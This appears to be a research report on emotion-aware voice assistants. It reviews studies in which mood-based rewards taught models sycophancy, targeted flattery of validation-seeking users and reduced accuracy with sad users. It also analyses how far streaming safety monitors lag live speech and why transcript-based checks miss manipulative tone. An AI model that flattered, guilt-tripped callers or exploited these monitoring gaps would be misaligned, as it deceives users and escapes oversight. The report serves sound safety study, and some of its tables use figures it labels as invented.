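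As the score rose during training, praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and an AI judge did rate the trained models' suggestions as better than the original model's. But the same pattern would appear if praise were simply the easiest way to lift a simulated user's mood.

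A later audit makes that second reading more plausible. *Can You Break RLVER?* (Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER models in 480 conversations with difficult simulated users, some of whom demanded unconditional validation. The best trained model scored 0.963 for improving the user's emotional state, compared with 0.761 for the same model without the training, but it was not measurably better at tracking that state.

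*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a side effect. About a quarter of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained models with such users making up between 0 and 50 percent of the simulated users, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

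Before training, the model told about 34 percent of at-fault posters that they were not to blame. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model still distinguished at-fault posters from others as well as before, but it sided with everyone more often. Asking it to be honest gave no measurable protection. The figure rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who made no request.

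In these runs, the model had no access to users' goals. When Zhang and colleagues revealed those goals during training, the model learned to side with users seeking validation at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely to side with other users who were at fault. Williams and colleagues found similar targeting.

The two studies suggest that a model flatters everyone a little when it cannot tell who wants flattery, but learns to flatter particular people heavily if it can. Voice could make this targeting more likely, because a pleading tone may reveal what someone hopes to hear. Neither team tested this, and a faint vocal cue might not be enough. In one run, Zhang and colleagues marked each type of user with a meaningless tag, and the model did not learn to target anyone.

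Other researchers have rewarded individual replies. *EIBench* (2026) describes a training reward for each turn that makes a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, whatever the final outcome. In *MICA* (2026), a separate judge scores each reply by the emotional shift that follows it. *EmoLLM* (2026) instead describes a reward for the emotional outcome of the whole conversation, along with scores for the quality of the model's reasoning. Rewarding single turns makes training more efficient, because the model learns which reply helped. But it also rewards replies that comfort someone now and leave them worse off by the end of the conversation, unless a reward for the final outcome outweighs the reward for the turn.

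### Warmth without a reward for mood

Training can make a model less honest with sad people even if nobody measures their mood. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the warm replies and asked the models questions with definite answers, on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories.

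The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. When users wrote that they were sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. When users stated a wrong belief along with the question, the gap was 11 points.

Three of the models were also trained on cold, blunt rewrites of the same replies, and their accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Warmth therefore probably caused the errors, rather than retraining in general. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and errors may come from human writing, since people often soften the truth to protect a relationship.

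All the users expressed their sadness in writing. Current audio models often fail to detect sadness in a voice when the words are neutral, so for now a tearful user who asks a plain question may get the same answer as anyone else. If the link between warmth and error also holds for speech, it could grow stronger as models get better at detecting sadness.

### Who is responsible for the steering

An assistant that exploits callers' emotions may do so because its developer wanted it to, because training produced the behaviour by accident, or because a business customer asked for it. The caller may hear the same thing in all three cases, but an investigator would need to look in a different place for each cause.

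A developer that intends to steer users' emotions has to build this into the system, for instance by choosing a reward that favours longer calls, and documents and training code would probably show it. Accidental steering leaves no such record. OpenAI did not plan to make GPT-4o sycophantic, and each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. Finding accidental steering requires comparing the model's behaviour across many conversations, including ones where a good answer would disappoint the user.

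A business customer can write something like "if the caller hesitates, sound hurt" into the assistant's instructions. This requires no access to the model's training, and the model's developer could find the sentence by reading the instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm also reduced accuracy, though less strongly and consistently than training did. Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* argues that instructions produce at best "a generic empathy register applied uniformly to every situation". Hume AI sells the training-based alternative, but its claim fits Ibrahim and colleagues' result and suggests that manipulation through instructions will be cruder than manipulation through training.

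The categories can overlap. If a company writes twenty versions of its instructions, tries each on a thousand callers and keeps the one that leads to the fewest cancellations, it has run a simple form of reinforcement learning without retraining the model. The winning version might contain only "speak gently and leave long pauses", and the company might never find out that it works by making people feel guilty.

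### Whether deployed voice models learn from vocal reactions

There seems to be no public technical evidence that any company trains a deployed voice model on its users' vocal reactions. The closest thing is a marketing claim by Hume AI, whose undated product page *Emotional intelligence for any application* says that its voice assistant EVI "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". The Decoder reported a similar claim by the company when EVI launched in 2024.

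The page does not explain whether "reactions" means tone of voice, words or ratings, or whether the learning changes the model itself. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Alan Cowen founded Hume to train models on people's emotional feedback, which makes the literal reading plausible. But Marketplace (2024) described the training material as podcasts, other media and recordings from the company's psychological experiments, none of which are live users' reactions.

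The lack of evidence about other companies means little, because developers don't routinely publish their rewards. OpenAI described the new thumbs-up reward only when it explained what had gone wrong with GPT-4o.

Published research on expressive speech models mostly uses feedback other than listeners' reactions. In *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a speech model score its own recordings for emotion, prosody and naturalness, then trained it to prefer the better ones. In *EmoOmni*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that describes a speaker's emotion, infers what the speaker wants, plans a response strategy and speaks accordingly. The system covers most of the feedback loop, but it was trained on single exchanges, many of them from films and television, so it never learned from how a listener reacted.

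Companies also collect listeners' ratings of voice models. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes a benchmark with 48,000 ratings of speech-to-speech systems and offers the same rating platform for reinforcement learning. If raters judge whether a voice suits the moment, they aren't rewarding the model for changing anyone's mood. Their ratings can still favour a warm voice over a useful answer, but they don't directly reward the model for learning what makes a particular caller give in.

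The missing step is technically small, because developers already have expressive full-duplex models, software that estimates emotion from a voice, and training methods that reward simulated changes in mood.

### Aiming the reward at long-term well-being

Defenders of emotion-aware training can argue that these failures come from rewarding the wrong thing. Cowen wanted AI to optimise for life satisfaction as well as pleasant moments. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimising language models for well-being, attributes sycophancy to rewards for short-term approval.

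This reply works in the tax example. Suppose the developer measures valence a week after the call. The user with a payment plan may feel 0.3 better than at the start of the call, and the soothed user, who now owes a penalty, may feel 0.3 worse. The mood term then rewards the honest reply more for any positive *b*.

Well-being is harder to train on than momentary emotion because there is much less data about it. Someone who talks to an assistant for ten minutes a day over three months produces about 10,800 useful readings of valence (how positive or negative they feel), or 120 per call, but only three answers to a monthly well-being survey. If the third answer is worse than the first, the cause could be any of the 90 conversations or something else in the person's life, such as a divorce. A developer could pool data from millions of users but would still struggle to work out which replies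 had helped.

Training a second model to predict the survey answers from the calls, and using its predictions as the reward, would have the same weakness as Cowen's proxies. The assistant would learn to produce whatever signs of well-being the second model relies on, such as laughter.

Longer horizons could also reward slower manipulation, such as lowering users' expectations so that they report more satisfaction. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

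Another option is to keep the mood term but limit its effect on the total reward. *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* says that the emotional reward must be separate from the task reward, so that a model can't raise one by sacrificing the other. Measuring the two separately doesn't prevent that trade if the developer then adds them together, as the formula above does. Multiplying them works better. If the reward is *S* × (1 + *b* × Δ*V*), then at *b* = 1 the honest reply scores 0.81, the kind and honest one 1.08, and the soothing one 0.45. With these numbers, the soothing reply always scores lower than the kind and honest one, however large *b* is.

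Penalties are less promising. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes subtracting from the reward when a reply's emotional tone is too similar to the user's. This could discourage a model from echoing someone's despair, but it would miss the soothing reply in the tax example, because the assistant is calm while the user is panicking. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising their model for siding with users who wanted to reflect on their own behaviour. The results varied between otherwise identical training runs, and in one the model became more likely to endorse at-fault posters who had asked for honesty.

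Multiplying the rewards still requires a measure of task success, and a lonely person's nightly conversation has none. For such conversations, developers could use long-term well-being to test assistants instead of training them on it. They could give two versions of an assistant to randomly chosen groups, ask both groups months later about their lives and friendships, and drop the version that left people worse off. Three surveys per person are too few to train on, but with enough people they can show which version did more harm. Because the model never trains on the answers, it has much less opportunity to learn to influence them.

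## What expressive voices do to the people who use them

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI have run a trial of roughly this kind on ChatGPT, though it lasted four weeks instead of months. They assigned people at random to a text chatbot, a businesslike voice or a warmer voice. At the end, they found that the version people used had no significant effect on how lonely they were, how much they socialised or how dependent they had become on the chatbot. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had.

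### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported the trial in March 2025. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), describes the same trial and an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants agreed to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and earned $100 for completing the study. One group could only type. The others had Advanced Voice Mode, with hidden instructions that made it either professional and emotionally distant (the "neutral voice") or more engaging than the normal product (the "engaging voice").

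The researchers also varied the topic. Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory." Others received a practical one, such as a request for help with budgeting, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. Three modes and three kinds of topic made nine groups of about 109 people each.

Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, socialising with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it from 1 to 5. The researchers took starting scores for dependence and problematic use only at the end of the first week, so those scores would include any attachment to the voice that formed within days.

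The March results seemed to favour voice slightly. Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent, and had less problematic use, than those with text. The advantage shrank with longer use. People who spent a long time with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people who used text for as long.

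Fang and colleagues revised the paper that October as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, and the new version no longer reports an advantage for voice. Its abstract says that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions". Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice reduces loneliness is relying on the older version.

The March analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which they decided after the researchers had assigned them a version. That adjustment can bias the comparison, so the revised result is easier to believe. Suppose the engaging voice draws lonely people into long conversations, while the heaviest users of the text version are mostly students writing essays. Comparing heavy users of the two versions would then mean comparing lonely people with students, and the voice would look harmful even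 if it harmed no one. Other patterns of use could make it look helpful. Random assignment makes the groups comparable only if the researchers compare everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to another.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

About 327 people finished the trial in each mode. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a random member of the worse-off group would do worse than one from the other group about 56 percent of the time. Adjusting for starting scores would make the trial somewhat more sensitive. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large average effect within four weeks, but weak evidence against a small one.

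It provides even less evidence about harm to a small minority. If the engaging voice raised dependence by one standard deviation in one out of twenty users and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 6,300 people in each group.

Several features of the trial could also have hidden a real effect. More than 60 percent of the people recruited did not complete it, and if those who were becoming uncomfortably attached were more likely to quit, the final scores would not include them. People in the voice groups could still type, which made their experience more like the text group's. Nobody chose the voice their assistant used, and nearly 70 percent had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. Phang and colleagues expect that these artificial conditions reduced emotional use, since most people who use a chatbot this way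 do so by choice.

The trial also cannot show whether a full-duplex assistant would affect people more than the turn-based Advanced Voice Mode did.

### Heavy users

The minimum chatbot use was 140 minutes over the four weeks. Most participants stayed close to that, but a few used the chatbot far more. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users socialised less by the end of the trial and had become more dependent on the chatbot. The correlation between total time and change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that change.

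That is a modest association, and the chatbot may not have caused it. People who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Fang and colleagues allowed for this and still found that longer use predicted less socialising at the end. But adjusting for starting scores cannot account for later events. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have stopped going out and started talking to ChatGPT every evening, and would appear in the data as a heavy user who had become isolated.

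Participants as a whole became less lonely and socialised less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway.

The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. It would be worrying if warm voices led people to talk more and talking more made them worse off. However, that group had only about 98 people across nine conditions, an average of 11 each, so one condition could easily have come first by chance.

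In the revised paper, people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, also tended to have higher dependence and more problematic use. This is another correlation, so trust might lead to dependence, or people might come to trust a chatbot they already depend on.

### How often people use ChatGPT emotionally

To study ordinary use, Phang and colleagues had a language model answer up to 25 questions about each conversation, such as whether the assistant had called the user "honey" or another pet name. Five broad questions covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 covered specific behaviour, and the model answered them only if it had answered "yes" to a related broad question. No human read the main set of conversations, which protected users' privacy but made errors harder to find.

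The software read only transcripts, even of the voice conversations, so it probably missed some of the emotion that distinguishes voice from text.

Even so, in a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most of the signs of emotional use appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. They were slightly more common in Standard Voice Mode, the older cascaded system, than in Advanced Voice Mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that users had not yet got used to the newer mode. People evidently have emotional conversations even with assistants that cannot hear how they feel.

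These figures can't show that speaking makes people more emotional. Someone who wants to talk about a divorce may choose voice because it feels more personal than typing. In the trial, participants were randomly assigned a version, and voice users did not clearly show more emotion than text users. The text chatbot's replies contained more of the emotional signs than even the engaging voice's replies. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which would explain most of the difference in ordinary use.

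The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one. Users did not clearly respond with more emotion themselves, although those who could choose a topic spent more of their conversations on small talk.

Emotional use was also concentrated in a small group. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. Even in this group, most people showed most signs of emotional use in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations. The tenth of users who showed a given sign most often showed it regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. The signs mostly became less frequent or stayed level over time, but a minority of users showed them increasingly often.

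A survey of 4,076 Advanced Voice Mode users had similar results. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for roughly 400 users, and in that group, those who considered ChatGPT a friend were more likely to talk to it affectionately and ask it for support. The survey may have missed many of the people who talk to ChatGPT most, because it was voluntary and appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

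Averages over all users are therefore a poor way to look for harm. OpenAI says its monitoring of emotional reliance on GPT-Live builds on this research. To work, that monitoring will need to track the people whose use is increasing, because they barely affect the average.

### Whether a voice changes what people decide

An assistant could also influence a single decision without making the user lonely or dependent. Before releasing GPT-4o's voice in 2024, OpenAI tested whether it could change political opinions. More than 3,800 people in the United States listened to political audio clips from either the model or a human, or talked with one of them. The model's clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as the human clips, and its conversations 65 percent as much as the human conversations. A week later the effects had almost vanished. OpenAI rated the voice a low persuasion risk and GPT-4o's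 text slightly higher, but it tested text on different questions, so the ratings do not show that text persuades better.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue about politics in writing with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and the chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims. Speech may be less persuasive than text because a voice assistant can't comfortably talk as fast as people read, so it makes fewer claims per minute. But a voice can also sound confident, which may make speech more persuasive.

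Alex Van Zant and Jonah Berger (2020) studied that advantage in human speakers. When they asked people to use their voices to persuade, listeners' attitudes and choices moved in the intended direction. The speakers talked louder and varied their volume more, which made them sound confident. The persuasion worked even when listeners noticed the attempt, because the speakers still seemed sincere. If the same is true of assistants, telling users that a voice is trying to persuade them may not protect them much.

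There is some evidence that synthetic voices also influence people's choices. Mateusz Dubiel and colleagues (2024) asked 101 people to choose between options read aloud by synthetic voices that differed in quality, pace and variation in pitch. The voice affected which option people chose, whatever the option was. A shopping assistant could exploit this by reading the sponsored product in a lively voice and its competitors in a dull one.

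None of these voices adapted to a listener's emotions, so the experiments do not show how much more influence an assistant would gain by detecting hesitation or distress and adjusting to it.

### Relief from distress and loneliness

The evidence for benefits has many of the same gaps. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Amanda*, 54 people talked through relationship problems with Amanda, a voice chatbot. They reported less distress about the problem and more confidence in handling conflict, both immediately afterwards and two weeks later. Their individual well-being did not change significantly. These results compare the same people before and after. People tend to seek help when a problem is at its worst, so some would have felt better two weeks later without Amanda.

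Limbic's *Voice-based AI therapy agents build stronger therapeutic relationships than text-based AI agents* (2025) describes a more controlled comparison. Thirty British adults each had one short therapeutic conversation by text and one by voice, with an AI that had the same instructions both times. The voice conversations scored higher on a standard questionnaire about the *therapeutic alliance*, the quality of the relationship between therapist and client.

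Limbic, which develops AI for mental health care, says the therapeutic alliance explains about 30 percent of the variation in how well talking therapy works. That looks too high, because the largest meta-analysis, by Christoph Flückiger and colleagues (2018), found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome, which corresponds to about 8 percent of the variation. A stronger alliance after one short conversation is promising, but it isn't evidence that patients recover.

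Emotionally responsive text chatbots have reduced loneliness in some experiments. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes an experiment in which students who used such a chatbot became less lonely and more resilient than a control group. The students rated their own loneliness and probably knew which group was supposed to improve, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. In several experiments, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people less lonely, mainly because they felt heard.

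It is less certain whether this continues with daily use. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues (2026) compared a highly supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human over repeated conversations. The human was better at easing loneliness, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A chatbot could still be useful to someone who has nobody to text late at night.

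An older experiment shows how hard it can be to separate benefit from exploitation. Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Rosalind Picard (2002) frustrated people with a computer game that kept stalling. Depending on the group, a text program then ignored their feelings, let them complain, or listened and expressed sympathy. Those who received sympathy then played the faulty game for longer than the others. They may have felt better, which was the aim, but the same effect would also benefit a company with a bad product and give it less reason to fix the problem.

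### Separating sensing from a pleasant voice

Klein's program asked people how they felt. A modern assistant can infer this from their voices, but none of these experiments measures the effect of that ability. In the ChatGPT trial, both voice groups used a model that could detect the user's tone, and only the assistant's manner differed. The text group had neither a voice nor tone detection. If the engaging voice had made people more dependent, the trial could not have shown whether this was because the assistant detected their moods or because it sounded pleasant.

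Two older experiments each include part of a better design. Clifford Nass and colleagues (2005) used films to make 40 people happy or upset, then put them in a driving simulator where the car spoke the same words in an energetic or a subdued voice. People drove more safely, and talked to the car more, when its voice matched their mood. The experimenters already knew each driver's mood, so the car did not need to sense it, and no group heard a voice unrelated to mood.

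Jonathan Gratch and colleagues (2007) did include such a comparison. Their on-screen listener nodded in response to some participants' voices and head movements, while for others it repeated nods it had made to somebody else. People felt more rapport with the responsive listener. The experiment tested only nodding during a short conversation, so it doesn't show whether responding to emotion changes people's decisions or makes them dependent.

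A trial to isolate sensing could combine these ideas. All participants would talk to an assistant with the same pleasant voice, and it would choose its words from a transcript. Only the way it chose its tone would differ. Suppose the assistant recommends the worse of two savings plans, with a small part of each participant's fee at stake, and the researchers count how many people accept. The figures here are invented:

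| Group | How the assistant chooses its tone | Accept the worse plan |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | From the emotion in this person's voice | 26% |
| Random | From emotion readings taken from someone else's call | 21% |
| Absent | Same friendly tone throughout | 20% |

The random group is needed because an assistant that adapts also sounds more varied, and people may like the variety itself. Here variety adds one percentage point, which is the difference between the random and absent groups. Responding to the right person's emotions adds another five points.

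Random adaptation could also put people off, for instance by sounding cheerful to someone in tears. If only 15 percent of the random group accepted the plan, the matched group would be 11 points ahead, but much of that gap would come from the random version's mistakes. The matched version would still be only six points ahead of the friendly assistant that never adapts, and that would be the fairer estimate of what a company gains by turning on emotion sensing.

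The researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the five-point difference. They would also have to check that the matched assistant's tone followed people's emotions. Many current models barely use the audio they receive, so a trial might find no effect only because the assistant was not responding to those emotions.

Speech-to-speech models make the trial harder because their words can also depend on the user's tone. One solution is to alter the audio before it reaches the model. Software could repeat each user's words in a flat synthetic voice for the absent group, and with a different caller's emotional delivery for the random group. This would add a delay, so the matched group's audio should go through similar software that keeps the user's own delivery.

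A second version of the trial could run for six months and measure loneliness, dependence and time spent with friends. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,600 people to finish in each group. The researchers should also question those who stop using the assistant. They would have to warn participants that the voice might react to their feelings and try to influence them. That warning could make participants more guarded than ordinary users, so the trial might underestimate the effect on people who haven't been warned.

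## Whether safety monitoring can keep up with live speech

A trial like this could show what an assistant does to people on average, but only months later. A streaming monitor has to catch a harmful sentence during the call, ideally before the user hears it. Whether it can do so depends largely on how far ahead of playback the assistant generates its speech.

### The time between turns

Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed replies in ten languages and found that people answer each other quickly in all of them. The typical gap was about 200 milliseconds, and the averages for each language ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to about 470 in Danish.

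Developers have spent years trying to match this speed. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported an average delay of 0.32 seconds, down from 5.4 seconds for the GPT-4 version of its original voice mode. Kyutai reported about 0.2 seconds for Moshi later that year.

People wait longer on a real phone. In Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026), engineers played recorded speech to the ChatGPT app on an iPhone the day after GPT-Live launched. The median time to the first sound of a reply was about 1.1 seconds for GPT-Live, 1.3 seconds for Advanced Voice Mode and 5 seconds for the original design. Agora sells networks for real-time audio and ran only 30 trials per condition on one phone, so these figures are approximate. The first sound could also be a filler such as "let me check that."

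A monitor cannot count on using that second. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) notes that open models such as Moshi and PersonaPlex reply sooner than GPT-Live and Gemini Live, and suggests that the commercial products wait to avoid interrupting people. During the wait, a monitor can examine what the user has just said, but it can do little about the assistant's reply because most of it does not exist yet.

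### Why full-duplex speech is harder to check than text

A chatbot can write its whole answer, have another model check it, and only then display it. The user waits a little longer but never sees a rejected answer. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* points out that a cascaded voice assistant can do the same, because it has the complete text before it starts speaking.

Many chatbots display text as they write it, which makes checking it harder but still manageable. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each finished sentence while the model writes the next one, and releases only the sentences that pass. Text models usually write faster than people read, so the reader may barely notice the delay.

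Turn-based speech-to-speech models also tend to generate speech faster than it plays. A model might generate a ten-second answer in three seconds, so a monitor can examine the end of the answer while the user is still hearing the beginning. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide to its software for turn-based assistants, explains that developers' own checks run by default after every 100 characters of the assistant's transcript, and again when the transcript is complete. A hundred characters is about 17 English words, which take around seven seconds to say. Such infrequent checks can work because the transcript is usually ahead of the voice, so, as OpenAI notes, a check can often stop unsafe output before the user hears it. Developers can also choose a longer interval, or check only once, at the end.

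Turns also give developers a natural point to check the user's words. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a check that runs on the transcript of each user turn before the model responds.

A full-duplex model loses most of this slack. It cannot finish a sentence far in advance, because the user may do something in the meantime that changes what it should say. The model in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) works in 80-millisecond frames. In each frame, it takes in new audio from the user, adds one token to its internal text (such as part of a word or a filler), and produces the next 80 milliseconds of speech. It must finish all this within 80 milliseconds, or frames pile up and the delay keeps growing.

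OpenAI has not published GPT-Live's frame length, but its engineers faced a similar constraint. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the system has to deliver every frame on schedule and that they kept buffering to a minimum. A little slack may remain, since a player can still have a second of audio waiting when the server stops generating, according to OpenAI's migration guide.

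### How many words get through

Suppose a monitor collects two seconds of the assistant's speech, takes 0.3 seconds to classify it and needs 0.1 seconds to cut the audio. If a harmful phrase begins at the start of the window, the user hears 2.4 seconds of speech before the audio stops. At 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second, that is six words, enough for the assistant to say "Please don't leave me like this" to a user who is about to end the call.

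In general, the number of words that get through is

speaking rate × (window + classification time + cutting time − added delay).

Faster hardware would help only slightly, since five-sixths of the time in this example is spent collecting speech. The surest way to keep unchecked speech from reaching the user is to delay the audio by 2.4 seconds. GPT-Live's first sound would then come about 3.5 seconds after the user stopped talking. An "mhmm" meant for a pause would arrive in the middle of the user's next sentence. If the user started to sob, the assistant would keep its old tone for at least another 2.4 seconds.

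OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* explains how developers can add such a delay, but recommends that most let the conversation continue while their checks run. It warns that a correction cannot take back audio the user has already heard. When developers withhold speech, the rejected words stay in the model's context. LiveKit, whose software many developers use to build voice applications, warns that GPT-Live may then refer to something the user never heard.

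The other option is a shorter window, which gives the monitor less context. "You'll regret this" could be a threat or a joke, and half a second of it might contain only "you'll." *SentGuard* reports that checks on single tokens evaluate fragments of meaning and give unstable decisions. Shorter windows also require more decisions per call, each of which could be a false alarm.

The table shows how this could work out in a call where the assistant speaks for five minutes and says nothing harmful. The error rates are invented, based on the assumption that the monitor makes more mistakes when it has less context.

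| Window | Words heard before the cut | Checks per call | False alarms per check | Calls with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2 | 600 | 0.3% | 84% |
| 2 seconds | 6 | 150 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 10 seconds | 26 | 30 | 0.05% | 1.5% |

Even if the half-second monitor were as accurate per check as the two-second one, it would raise a false alarm in 45 percent of calls. The calculation treats errors as independent. Real errors would probably cluster, so fewer calls would have false alarms, but some voices would set off many of them.

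A reasonably fast monitor should be able to keep up with live speech indefinitely, staying a few words behind it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) argues that, for text, what matters is how fast a monitor is compared with the model it watches. By that measure, speech is easier to keep up with than text, because a voice assistant has to speak at a pace people can follow, while a text model can produce dozens of words a second.

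A monitor that cuts in after six words can still prevent most of the harm from dangerous instructions, which usually take many words, but a guilt-inducing plea may already have affected the user by then.

### How OpenAI checks GPT-Live

OpenAI checks both what users say and what GPT-Live generates during the conversation. When the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer the model toward a different answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support on the screen. In higher-risk cases it can end the call. This range of responses is sensible given how common false alarms could be. It might be tolerable to wrongly steer 14 percent of harmless calls, but not to end them.

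OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live also reports two sets of safety tests, one based on recordings from users who had agreed to share them and the other on synthetic prompts. A higher score is better. These are some of the results for the larger GPT-Live model and its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode:

| Category | Real users' prompts: old model | Real users' prompts: GPT-Live | Synthetic prompts: old model | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live |
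|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The larger model scored lower than its predecessor in only one of the six categories tested on real users' prompts, emotional reliance, where the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The drop was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. If the scores are pass rates and the two results are treated as separate samples, a drop of this size would need at least about 270 prompts per model to be significant, but OpenAI does not say how many prompts it used.

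There is still some reason to take the drop seriously, because OpenAI built the test around cases that the old models had not handled ideally. Choosing cases this way tends to favor a new model, since some of the old models' poor answers will have been bad luck.

GPT-Live improved greatly on synthetic prompts, but OpenAI wrote those prompts from its safety policies, so they represent clear risks. The real conversations were often longer and more ambiguous. GPT-Live may have become better at handling explicit statements of dependence, such as "you're the only one I need", without becoming better at noticing dependence that users don't state.

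It is also unclear whether anyone scored how the replies sounded. OpenAI transcribed the real users' audio but calls the tests "voice-native", which suggests that GPT-Live received the recordings and not just the transcripts. OpenAI does not say whether the grader heard GPT-Live's replies or read them. A grader that only read them would give a goodbye the same score whether it sounded kind or hurt.

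None of these scores measures how well the live checks work. The red teamers tested the model with its system-level safeguards switched off, and OpenAI gives no figures for how quickly the checks act, how much they miss or how often they interrupt harmless conversations.

### What a transcript leaves out

Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work with separate user and assistant turns, according to Uberti and Malkani. GPT-Live does not produce turns, so a server reconstructs them from partial transcripts and timing. The words, timing and even speaker of the newest message can change as more audio arrives. A safety check can either act on this provisional version and risk acting on a mistake, or wait for the final version and act later.

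The transcript leaves out some of the conversation. LiveKit notes that GPT-Live's laughter does not appear in its transcript. When the assistant murmurs "mm hmm" while a user is talking, OpenAI's server may not record it as a separate message. Omitting these murmurs keeps the chat history readable, but the history then lacks a signal that can encourage someone to continue.

Tone is still the biggest loss when a monitor reads a transcript. If a user asks to cancel a subscription and the assistant replies, "Of course. I can do that for you," the monitor would approve the reply whether the assistant said it briskly or in a small, hurt voice.

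*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a monitor designed around this problem. One part checks the sound itself for things like screams or a child's voice, and another transcribes the speech and checks the words. A third part combines the results, because some risks, such as sexual content in a child's voice, exist only in combination. The combined monitor was more accurate than Gemini 3 acting as a monitor, with about half the delay. Kang and colleagues built their list of risks from the published policies of more than 20 audio platforms. The list covers sounds, impersonation and harmful content, but not an assistant that uses its tone to make someone feel guilty.

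### Whether anyone can hear manipulation

A monitor for manipulative speech would need examples to learn from, and people would have to agree on which are manipulative. *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi‑Speaker Dialogue* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of this problem. Its dataset, SpeechMentalManip, consists of synthetic voices reading film dialogues that earlier researchers had labeled as manipulative or not.

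They then used Qwen2.5-Omni, an open audio model, to classify 340 of the recordings. It caught 87 of the 250 manipulative ones (34.8 percent) and correctly passed 74 of the other 90 (82.2 percent). As a live monitor, it would miss most manipulation and flag nearly one in five harmless conversations.

The model usually attributed its alarms to intimidation or seduction, which can be easy to hear. It never attributed a correct alarm to "playing the victim role", although that tactic appears in the collection and is the closest match to an assistant that sounds hurt when a customer wants to leave.

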